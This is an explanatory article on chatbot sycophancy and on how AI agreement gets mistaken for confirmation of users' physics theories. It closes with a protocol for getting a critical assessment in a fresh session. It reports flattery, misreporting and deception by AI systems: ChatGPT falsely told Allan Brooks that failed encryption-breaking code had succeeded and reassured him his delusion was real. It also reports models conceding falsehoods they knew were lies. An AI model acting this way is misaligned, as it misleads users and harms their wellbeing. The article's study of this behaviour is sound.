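# Testing scientific ideas that an AI model says are new and confirmed

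## How a chatbot's agreement comes to be taken for confirmation

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer users' questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known chatbots of this kind. Some people use them to develop their own scientific ideas, especially in physics. Some of these people come to believe that the chatbot has confirmed a discovery, even though nobody has tested the idea against anything outside the conversation.

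Confirmation bias leads people to seek, notice and remember whatever fits a belief they already hold. In a conversation with a chatbot, it combines with the model's sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The user comes away with a claimed confirmation, which is a model's statement that the idea is right, or material the model produced (a calculation, simulation, plot or citation) that someone offers as support.

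A sentence such as "you've solved it" combines three claims that need separate support. The first is that the idea is coherent, meaning that its parts do not contradict each other and its equations mean something definite. The second is that it is new, meaning that nobody has published it before under any name. The third is that it is true, meaning that the world behaves this way. The steady-state theory of the universe, which Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed in 1948, is coherent, but it is no longer new, and the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang counts heavily against it. Careful reading can settle a good deal about coherence, but checking newness takes a search of the literature, and checking truth takes data, which conversation cannot produce.

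### Where the agreement comes from

The standard explanation for sycophancy is that chatbots are trained to win human approval. Developers first train a model on raw text, then fine-tune it on example questions with good answers. Next, they commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot until the reward model gives its answers high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the raters like being told they are right, answers that do so will get higher scores.

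Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. Take a question in which the user holds a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that endorse the belief before this stage of training. In an idealized version of the training, that share changes by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\left(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

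Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the answers that endorse the belief, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the answers that don't. The reward is $r$, the strength of the training is $\beta$, and $Z$ is a positive constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Agreement grows whenever $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$. It barely changes when $p$ is close to zero, which is when the model already contradicts the belief almost every time.

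The share of real chatbots' sycophancy that comes from preference training is less clear than people usually assume. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open models after every stage of training, using three different sycophancy tests. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On the test of social flattery, which scores how far a model protects the user's self-image, the raw models scored between 41 and 53 percent. Fine-tuning on example answers raised the scores to between 75 and 84 percent, and preference training then changed them by at most 4 points. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test. These models are small, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on the big commercial chatbots because the companies do not release the intermediate versions.

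People's choices between answers also favor agreement somewhat. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded three large collections of these choices. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference came from cases where the user was right, but a model trained on such data could still learn to agree regardless. Human approval is one of several reasons chatbots agree with users.

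Information about the user in a model's input can also make it more likely to agree. Bhattacharjee's group found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations add similar information to their own input, and someone who has spent weeks discussing a theory with one has given it plenty.

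### The usual course of a case

A case tends to start with a vague idea, such as a hunch about time or a pattern in the constants of nature. The model turns the idea into equations, names it, and praises it, often before writing the equations. A commenter on *Microdosing Vibe Physics*, a blog post about doing theoretical physics by chatting with an AI, had spent six months developing physics ideas with ChatGPT and Grok. The commenter wrote that the models called every idea brilliant before evaluating it, and that the affirmation was "addictive psychologically." With each round, the user becomes more confident and the theory grows, but no one tests it.

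The best evidence that this is a pattern comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Its two lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team used software to read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a four-step scale for, among other things, "reality distortion potential," the potential to leave the user with false beliefs. It also described what happened in the flagged conversations. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group.

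One of the clusters, rated moderate in severity, is named "Pseudo-Scientific Breakthrough Validation in Physics and Mathematics." Over roughly 15 to 60 exchanges per conversation, Claude praised untested frameworks and number patterns with words like "BREAKTHROUGH," "GENIUS" and "PhD-LEVEL." Users who began uncertain ended up asserting that they had explained dark matter or quantum gravity, or derived the fundamental constants, and Claude rarely questioned the scale of the claim. Across reality distortion generally, most clusters also escalated as the conversation went on, and users seldom tested their beliefs. The most common mechanism was validation of what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare.

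The study does not show how common the physics cases are. Severe reality distortion of every kind turned up in 0.076 percent of conversations, but the physics cluster sits one grade lower, and Sharma and colleagues give no count for it. They studied one company's chatbot and saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not distinguish a user who checked the idea elsewhere from one who never did. They also warn that the classifiers made mistakes and that the cluster summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts. Opus's grades fell within one step of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. A language model, not a physicist, classified ideas as pseudo-science, so a sound idea from an excitable author could in principle have landed in the cluster.

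In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and also for those where the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. A person in the middle of such a conversation will find it hard to notice that anything is wrong.

### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

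The most closely documented person is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto who never finished high school. He gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history, and its reporters analyzed the transcript of more than 3,000 pages. DT Next syndicated their August 2025 account as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), in the magazine Toronto Life, tells the story at greater length.

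On May 6, 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number. Later in the conversation, he remarked that mathematics looked to him like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful." Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, said ChatGPT's answers had been mostly straightforward and accurate until that point, then became flattering. When Brooks wondered whether numbers might change over time, ChatGPT named the idea "chronoarithmics" and guided him through code he could not read. Within days the theory supposedly applied to logistics, astronomy and quantum physics, and then to breaking the encryption that protects the world's banks.

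Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered "not even remotely crazy" and gave Leonardo da Vinci as an example of what people can do without a degree. A week later he asked whether the whole thing was a role-playing loop that existed only inside the conversation, and ChatGPT replied that it was not. Milton reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety tools over one stretch of more than 200 messages. ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91 percent.

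Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had no way to tell that these reports were false. Neither the formulas nor the programs persuaded Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who looked at the material for the Times. At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to security agencies and to cryptographers across North America. One expert answered, sent him puzzles to crack with the new theory, and then stopped responding. Those puzzles are the only outside test that anyone offered him in either account.

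He stopped believing in the discovery because researchers didn't reply to him and because he asked a chatbot a better question. By late May he had written to dozens of junior researchers, this time about a supposed message from aliens. None replied, which he found harder to explain away than being ignored by famous researchers. He had already tried the theory on Gemini, Google's chatbot, which replied that it "wouldn't just be genius." Now he realized that his wording had been leading. On May 24 he opened a new chat with Gemini, described the discovery as a hypothetical, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)." He carried messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until ChatGPT agreed that the work was fake.

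The Times reporters attributed Gemini's verdict to its seeing the story fresh, and supported this with an experiment. They gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and had each write the next reply. Both went along with the breakthrough, wherever in the story they started. The experiment was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time. But chronoarithmics was equally baseless each time Gemini assessed it, and Milton's detail about the earlier, leading question suggests that the wording mattered too and that consulting a second chatbot was not enough by itself.

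Brooks's case is extreme. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic. The case is still useful to people who have a speculative idea but no such crisis, because it shows how little his many checks tested his idea while they all went through the same conversation.

Similar cases have occurred in physics. The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) reports that Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin, asked ChatGPT to find the flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel, which sounds like the right request. He still became convinced that he had made a breakthrough, and when he questioned ChatGPT's validation, it encouraged him. Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading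 to psychosis*, reports that Irwin is suing OpenAI, alleging "endless affirmations" and a hospitalization of more than 60 days.

Milton describes two more cases. In both, the correction came from outside the conversation with the chatbot. Joe Alary, from a Toronto suburb, spent five months and more than $25,000 while a chatbot persuaded him that he was on the way to a grand unified theory of physics. The episode ended when programmers he had hired opened his files and found meaningless blocks of pseudo-code. Tom Millar of Sudbury proposed a theory of the Big Bang, and ChatGPT praised him as a visionary. He gave up the theory only after his wife left him.

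*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers coded 15.5 percent of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. Because they selected users who had reported harm, this figure describes conversations within delusional spirals and can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users enter one.

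### Why speculative fields are exposed

Weakness at physics no longer explains why chatbots agree with mistaken ideas. *Microdosing Vibe Physics* gave that explanation in 2025, calling AI "awful at checking things," but models of late 2026 are strong at physics calculation. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 unpublished research problems correctly on the TheoPhysEval benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of a PhD thesis that had taken its author a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, credits Claude Opus in recent papers. This strength doesn't protect a user whose starting assumption is wrong, because a model can carry a baseless assumption through pages of correct algebra, and the result will look better than anything Brooks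 was shown.

In a speculative field, theories have gone far beyond the data that could decide between them, so there is nothing to check a new idea against. The standard example is quantum gravity, the attempt to join quantum mechanics to Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists generally expect its characteristic effects at energies around $10^{19}$ GeV, about a million billion times what the Large Hadron Collider reaches. Engineers can test an idea about bridges fairly soon, but an idea about the structure of spacetime at the smallest scale, right or wrong, may not be tested in its author's lifetime.

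The formula from Shapira and colleagues suggests a further reason, although they do not apply it to physics. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when a model firmly contradicts a belief, such as the claim that heavy objects fall faster than light ones in a vacuum, and is largest when $p$ is one half. Textbooks contain no correction for a newly invented theory of quantum gravity, so a model's answers may well be divided between encouragement and doubt, in which case training that favors agreement can change them the most.

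Technical language adds to the problem because it is easy to imitate and hard for an outsider to judge. Tao objected that chronoarithmics blurred precise mathematical terms with informal readings of the same words, and he noted that a chatbot's long, numbered replies look rigorous whether or not they are. The LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* lists "quantum," "emergent" and "coherence" among its warning signs because they appear so often in these theories. AI systems can also be swayed by technical language. In *PseudoBench* (2026), automated research systems resisted pseudoscientific claims less when the claims took on the form and language of legitimate science.

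Few people can see through the language, and they have no obligation to answer a stranger. Their silence is also hard to interpret, since a specialist may ignore a letter because the theory in it is hopeless or because they had no time to open it. While Brooks was waiting to hear from the security agencies, ChatGPT told him that nobody was answering because his findings were so serious.

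## What a model's agreement is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in an idea. It is simplest to use with odds, which set the chance that the idea is true against the chance that it is false, so a 1 percent chance becomes odds of 1 to 99. For a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid E)}{P(\text{false}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{true})}{P(E\mid\text{false})}$$

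The fraction just after the equals sign is the prior odds, or the odds before the evidence came in. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the idea is true divided by its probability if the idea is false. Evidence with a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks, because it is equally likely whether the idea is true or false.

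### One endorsement, and three

Suppose an idea has a 1 percent chance of being right, and its author shows it to a chatbot that endorses 95 percent of right ideas and 80 percent of wrong ones. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so it raises the odds that the idea is right from 1:99 to 1.19:99, and the probability from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. Out of 10,000 such ideas, the chatbot would endorse 95 of the 100 that are right and 7,920 of the 9,900 that are wrong.

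Praise from a chatbot that recognizes 95 percent of good ideas is still nearly worthless as evidence, because the likelihood ratio depends just as much on how often it endorses bad ones. For one endorsement to raise this idea's chance of being good to 50 percent, the chatbot would have to endorse fewer than 1 in 100 bad ideas.

A user might assume that the chatbot is five times as likely to endorse a right idea as a wrong one, and collect three endorsements: one for the original hunch, one for the equations, and one after asking whether the chatbot is sure. Treating them as independent, the user multiplies the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and gets 125 to 99, or about 56 percent. With the true ratio of 1.19, even three independent endorsements would raise the chance to only 1.7 percent.

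A model's repeated endorsements of an idea are not independent. If a model endorses a wrong idea because it is elegantly phrased, it will probably do so again for the same reason, so the second endorsement adds less evidence than the first. Several models may share the same weakness. Asking a model to think again can even make its agreement less reliable. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which rounds of reconsideration and refinement made models more sycophantic than they were in a single reply.

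Criticism from the same chatbot is stronger evidence than its praise. It rejects 5 percent of good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones, so it rejects good ideas a quarter as often as bad ones. If an idea has a 50 percent chance of being right, a rejection lowers that chance to 20 percent, while an endorsement raises it to only 54 percent. This holds when nobody has told the chatbot to be harsh, because telling it to find fault will make it reject more good ideas too.

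All these figures concern whether the idea is true. Agreement from a model that is good at algebra can be much better evidence that the equations are consistent, because such a model will miss few contradictions.

### When the chatbot chooses the examples

A chatbot can mislead without praising anyone. When asked for examples or facts that bear on an idea, it may pick the ones that support it. Batista and Griffiths (*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 2026) worked out how this affects a person who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world.

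The person has seen some data $d_0$ and believes each hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h\mid d_0)$. They pick one hypothesis, $h^*$, with that same probability, and tell the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores $h^*$ and returns data from the world. After $n$ pieces of data, the logarithm of the person's belief in $h$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\log p(h\mid d_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(d_i\mid h)$$

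As data accumulate, they outweigh a person's starting belief and most strongly support the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to what happens. If one of the hypotheses is true, the person ends up believing it.

A sycophantic chatbot draws its data from $p(d\mid h^*)$ instead, which means it returns what one would typically see if the user were right. The user updates as before. Averaged over the hypotheses users might name and the data they might get back, the new belief in $h$ is

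$$\sum_{d_1}\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)\;=\;p(h\mid d_0)$$

The sum over $h^*$ is how often the chatbot produces each piece of data, and the denominator is how often the user expected to see it. These are equal, so they cancel, and the average belief does not change. The true state of the world does not appear in the formula.

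Suppose a thousand users each give theory A a 70 percent chance and theory B 30 percent, so 700 of them name A to the chatbot and 300 name B. A certain observation is 80 percent likely if A is true and 40 percent likely if B is true. The users who named A get that observation 80 percent of the time, and their average belief in A rises to about 75 percent. Those who named B get it 40 percent of the time, and their average belief in B rises from 30 to about 41 percent. Each group now has more confidence, on average, in the theory it named, but the average belief in A across all thousand users is still 70 percent, whichever theory is true.

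A user who keeps naming the same hypothesis $h^*$ over many rounds receives repeated samples from $p(d\mid h^*)$. This user becomes nearly certain of $h^*$, for the same reason that a user given unbiased data becomes nearly certain of the truth. The argument assumes that the user stays with one hypothesis and misjudges where the data come from. A user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would give each one a likelihood ratio of 1, because the chatbot would have been just as likely to produce it if the hypothesis were false.

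### The experiment with number triples

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told participants that 2-4-6 fit a secret rule. They proposed other triples, heard whether each fit, and tried to work out the rule, which was simply "increasing numbers."

In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. The chatbot, GPT-5.1-Chat, showed participants a new triple in each of three rounds, instead of having them propose their own. Participants stated their current guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's hidden instructions.

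| The chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Show even-number triples from a fixed random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Show even-number triples that break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Praise the participant, with no instruction about triples | 11.8% | shown only in a graph |
| Show even-number triples that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
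| Run the task, with no further instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random triples, and they finished more confident than they began. Seven in ten of those who saw random triples also failed to find the rule, but they lost most of their confidence in their guesses.

The gap in discovery between the default chatbot and random triples is large, with a 95 percent interval of 13 to 34 points, though Batista and Griffiths had not preregistered this comparison. One comparison they had preregistered, between triples that fit the guess and triples that broke it, gave a difference in discovery that could be due to chance. Slightly more people found the rule when the chatbot praised them than with the default chatbot, about six more in groups of roughly 100, so praise alone does not seem to have kept people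 from finding it.

The task was abstract and took the median participant 5.4 minutes, with nothing at stake. A person who has spent months on a theory may be harder to sway, or may be even readier to accept examples that fit. Dropout was also uneven. Of the people who saw random triples, 16.1 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those who saw triples that fit their guess. That probably distorts the confidence figures somewhat, but it can hardly explain the gap in how many people found the rule. Even if a sixth of the random group had quit and all of them would have failed, about 25 percent of that group would still have found the rule. The experiment doesn't show why the default chatbot chose the examples it did. One possible reason is training that rewards agreement, and another is that the model treated a stated guess as a request to illustrate it.

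### When looking for confirmation makes sense

Wason's participants mostly proposed triples that fit their own guess. Psychologists call this a positive test, which means testing a case where your hypothesis predicts a "yes." Klayman and Ha (1987) showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that this is often the quickest way to find out that you are wrong, because a single "no" refutes the hypothesis. For years before that, many psychologists had treated the habit as a plain error.

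Let $p(t)$ be the share of all cases that have the property in question, and suppose the hypothesis picks out a share of about the same size. Write $z^+$ for the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and $z^-$ for the chance that a negative test does, a negative test being a case where the hypothesis predicts "no." Then

$$z^+\approx z^-\,\frac{1-p(t)}{p(t)}$$

If one case in ten has the property, a positive test, which checks a case the hypothesis predicts will have it, is about nine times as likely to expose a mistake as a negative test, which checks a case the hypothesis predicts won't. For example, someone with a theory about who catches a rare disease learns more by examining people the theory predicts are at risk, some of whom will be healthy, than by looking for patients among everyone else.

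Positive tests fail when the hypothesis covers only some of the cases that the true rule covers. In Wason's original task, the rule was any increasing triple, so a participant who guessed "increasing by 2" could have tried triples that fit the guess forever and heard "yes" each time. Only a triple that broke the guessed rule but fit the true one, such as 2-4-7, would have exposed the mistake. The same problem arises when the author of a new theory of physics checks it only against results that the accepted theory also predicts. Both theories pass, and each match has a likelihood ratio of 1. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can also pass such checks.

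Klayman and Ha also describe a variation of Wason's task in which the experimenters labeled increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering "yes" or "no." Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem far more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests on both. Someone proposing a theory could do the same by looking for cases where the accepted theory should succeed, which may be easier than trying to doubt their own idea.

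Batista and Griffiths used an even-number rule, which only partly overlaps with the guess "increasing by 2." A participant free to propose triples could have run a positive test with 1-3-5, which fits the guess but breaks the rule, and learned that the guess was wrong. The chatbot instructed to confirm showed only triples that fit both the guess and the rule. Positive testing works because it risks a "no," and the chatbot's choice of triples removed that risk.

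### Measured rates of sycophancy

Calculating a likelihood ratio for a model's agreement requires knowing how often it agrees with good ideas and how often it agrees with bad ones, and sycophancy tests rarely measure both. The tests also cover different kinds of behavior. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) distinguishes factual sycophancy, where a model accepts a false claim, from overpraising a user's work and from overvalidating a user's personal judgments, and warns that reducing one may not reduce the others. Most of the available numbers are for factual sycophancy, so they don't directly measure overpraise, which is the kind mostly involved when a model praises a user's physics theory.

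An overall sycophancy rate can overstate how often models are led into error, because it may also count changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 benchmark called SycEval, in which models changed their answers to suit the user in 58.2 percent of cases on medical and mathematical questions. They went from a right answer to a wrong one, which Yang and colleagues call "regressive" sycophancy, in only 14.7 percent of cases. The other changes were "progressive," from a wrong answer to a right one. In another 2025 study that Batista and Griffiths cite, a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

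The newest models with detailed results often give in during long arguments. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a user who is sure of a false everyday claim, never concedes, and brings a new argument in each message. GPT-5.6 Terra asserted the falsehood as its own view for 25 percent of the claims within five exchanges and for 65 percent within 25 exchanges. The figures were 42 and 74 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 50 and 92 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 51 and 97 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

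This is a harsh test. It ends at the first lapse, so a model that would have recovered in its next reply still counts as having given in. Between 2 and 8 points of each score also come from questions the model got wrong at the start. Still, someone who has spent months on a theory is more like this simulated user than like a person asking a single question. The test questions also have known answers. DeepSeek, for example, was correctly defending the view that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, not weight, and gave it up in the twelfth exchange, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Where Tang and colleagues could read such reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the lapses they analyzed.

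A model has less basis for resisting a user's opinion when a question has no agreed answer. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that when two open models chose between two answers to philosophy questions, Gemma 2 27B picked the one that matched the user's stated opinion 59.7 percent of the time and Qwen 3 32B did so 84 percent of the time. A random choice would match half the time. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which used probability exercises, reports only a weak link between how well a model reasons and how well it resists a wrong suggestion. Some of the best reasoners were highly vulnerable when the wrong suggestion came with a justification written by another model. People who paste one chatbot's derivation into another supply this kind of justification.

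Models judge claims more accurately when nobody argues with them. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked more than 25 model versions to rate the scientific credibility of statements from 0 to 100. A consensus claim about evolution scored 95 or more and a refuted one scored 5 or less, so the answer to a neutral question can have a high likelihood ratio on settled science. A third statement used real evolutionary concepts to reach an unsupported conclusion about ethnic groups. In November 2025, most models rated it between 15 and 45, but the standard Fast versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, rated it 70 to 75.

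Those ratings were also unstable. The web version of Grok 4 gave scores scattered between 10 and 92, then within two weeks, without any announcement, gave steady scores of 70 to 75. Three months later, Grok 4.1 Fast gave 75 when programs queried it directly and mostly 0 on the website. A user therefore cannot rely on a published likelihood ratio for a chatbot, because the company may have changed the chatbot's behavior since the last test.

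### Whether the problem has shrunk

Blatant validation seems to have decreased since spring 2025, when Allan Brooks was talking to ChatGPT. Reviewers in the audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor GPT-5 in conversations with delusional users. One wrote that GPT-4o had escalated a delusion without restraint. GPT-5 challenged false claims more often, though it tended to begin with a sentence that seemed to validate them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy over Sonnet 4.6, and slightly more likely to give needlessly discouraging replies. But Sonnet 5 gave in on 74 percent of the false facts in SPINE.

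Other evidence points the opposite way. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a November 2026 news report from the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses had faded, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invented citations. But three weaknesses had grown stronger, including agreeing with the user. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, uses press reports to summarize a March 2026 study in *Science* that found agreement was still common in personal matters. Eleven models took the writer's side in 51 percent of about 2,000 Reddit posts where most human commenters had found the writer in the wrong.

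These results are hard to combine into a trend. As *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out, the measured rate changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and researchers often use automated scoring without checking it against human judgment. The safest reading is that companies have reduced open flattery, but models still often yield to persistent users.

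A chatbot can agree less often without its agreement becoming better evidence. One that endorses 60 percent of good ideas and 50 percent of bad ones agrees far less often than the chatbot in the example above, but its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which is almost the same as in that example.

### Mathematical models of belief spirals

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot. The user starts undecided about a yes-or-no question and in each round answers "yes" or "no" with the probability they currently give that answer. The chatbot sees two facts. With probability $\pi$ it reports whatever will most support the user's answer, true or not, and otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5,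 but twelve more facts on one side than on the other are enough to raise the user's confidence in that side from 50 percent to over 99 percent.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who at some point became 99 percent sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The share was clearly higher at a sycophancy level of $\pi=0.1$ and reached one half when the chatbot always flattered. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. A list of accurate, properly cited findings that support someone's theory can therefore still mislead them if a chatbot compiled it to please them.

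Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 percent as a rough value of $\pi$ for real models. They take it from SycEval, where most switches were to right answers, so the figure is probably too high. Their result does not depend on this figure, because the harm begins at much lower values of $\pi$.

The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title is more debatable. The user in these first simulations reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. When the researchers simulated a user who suspects sycophancy and estimates its level, far fewer spiraled. If a user's picture of the chatbot is correct, evidence leaves the average odds on a false hypothesis unchanged. So at most about 1 in 99 such users who start from even odds can ever become 99 percent sure of it, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. Sycophancy still raised the rate within that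 limit, mostly at moderate levels, where it is harder to detect. A user who knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies would be fairly safe, but real users do not know that.

Later work disputes other parts of this picture. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) criticizes earlier models for explaining the swings between beliefs with heuristic arguments, and offers equations in which a user's belief has two stable states, one of them delusional. In these equations, strong enough outside evidence can move the user out of the delusional state, while weak evidence leaves the user there. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects more broadly that such accounts reduce the danger to the strengthening of particular beliefs. That objection has force for mental illness, which is the paper's subject, but it matters less for judging whether a theory is right.

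More basically, the chatbot may not influence the user at all, since people have long built radio and television into delusions they would have had anyway. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with time. A version in which the chatbot only echoed the user fit the logs much worse than one in which each influenced the other. But this evidence comes from the timing of the messages, so something the model leaves out could still have caused the delusional messages on both sides. A language model also labeled the messages, and about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters.

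The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, and this effect lasted several times longer than the user's influence on it. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues don't include this self-influence. In them, a user who voices a doubt gets facts that support it, whereas ChatGPT reassured Brooks that the discovery was real when he voiced doubts.

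## Getting a critical assessment from models and specialists

In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, a chatbot's own earlier messages did more than the user's to keep it repeating a delusion. An author who wants a critical opinion from a model should therefore start a fresh session, in which the model has no memory of the user or of earlier discussion of the idea. This takes a few minutes to set up.

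### The fresh-session check

A user of the forum LessWrong called eggsyntax gives a protocol for this check in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*. The post begins with warning signs. The conversation has run past about eight exchanges, or the chatbot's memory is on. The chatbot supplied some of the mathematics or code. The idea combines several fields and uses newly invented terms, and its author has never published peer-reviewed work in the area. The chatbot praises the author as well as the idea, or treats the author's doubts as a sign that the idea is right. These signs are eggsyntax's own judgment, and an outsider with a sound idea could show several of them, so they are only a reason to run the check:

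1. Open a session with a leading model that has never seen the idea, ideally from a new account. Otherwise, turn off memory, personalization and custom instructions.
2. Decide how much weight the answer will carry before seeing it.
3. Attach one document that contains the idea and all the evidence for it, without saying whose it is.
4. Ask for a 200-word summary, then ask how far the work is valid, how far it is new, and whether the mathematics contains errors.
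5. Mention that some people do real research with chatbots and that chatbots have fooled others, and ask which this is. Ask the model to keep several hypotheses open and give each a probability.
6. Keep any criticism away from the original chatbot, which may argue it away. Keep the new conversation short too, because the new model may start to agree once it can tell what the author wants.

The second step is easy to skip. The chatbot from the earlier example endorses 95 percent of good ideas and 80 percent of bad ones. An author who uses it and gives the idea a 10 percent chance of being good should write down "12 percent if it approves, 3 percent if it rejects." An author who would dismiss a rejection as a misunderstanding should not count an approval as evidence.

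Authors also need to set the number of sessions in advance. If a better model approves only 20 percent of bad ideas, and its verdicts are independent across sessions, an author with a bad idea has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one approval within five sessions.

The rest of the post sets a stricter standard, under which an idea counts as science only if it has a specific, testable, quantitative hypothesis, an experiment, a public record of the prediction made beforehand, and a result. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected that this is too narrow, because scientists also survey, build instruments, fit formulas to data and explain existing results. Steiner added that a theory can be good science if it makes the same predictions as the accepted theory in a simpler way. Steiner also feared that readers would see the rules as a way to shut them out, and proposed asking instead whether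 the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

In reply, eggsyntax agreed with most of this but was reluctant to soften the rule, because many of the ideas eggsyntax had read were too loose to produce a concrete prediction, and readers fooled by a chatbot would assume that any exception applied to them. Steiner is right about science in general, but the dispute matters less when someone says an idea is *confirmed*, because that claim needs a test whatever else counts as science.

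### How the wording changes the answer

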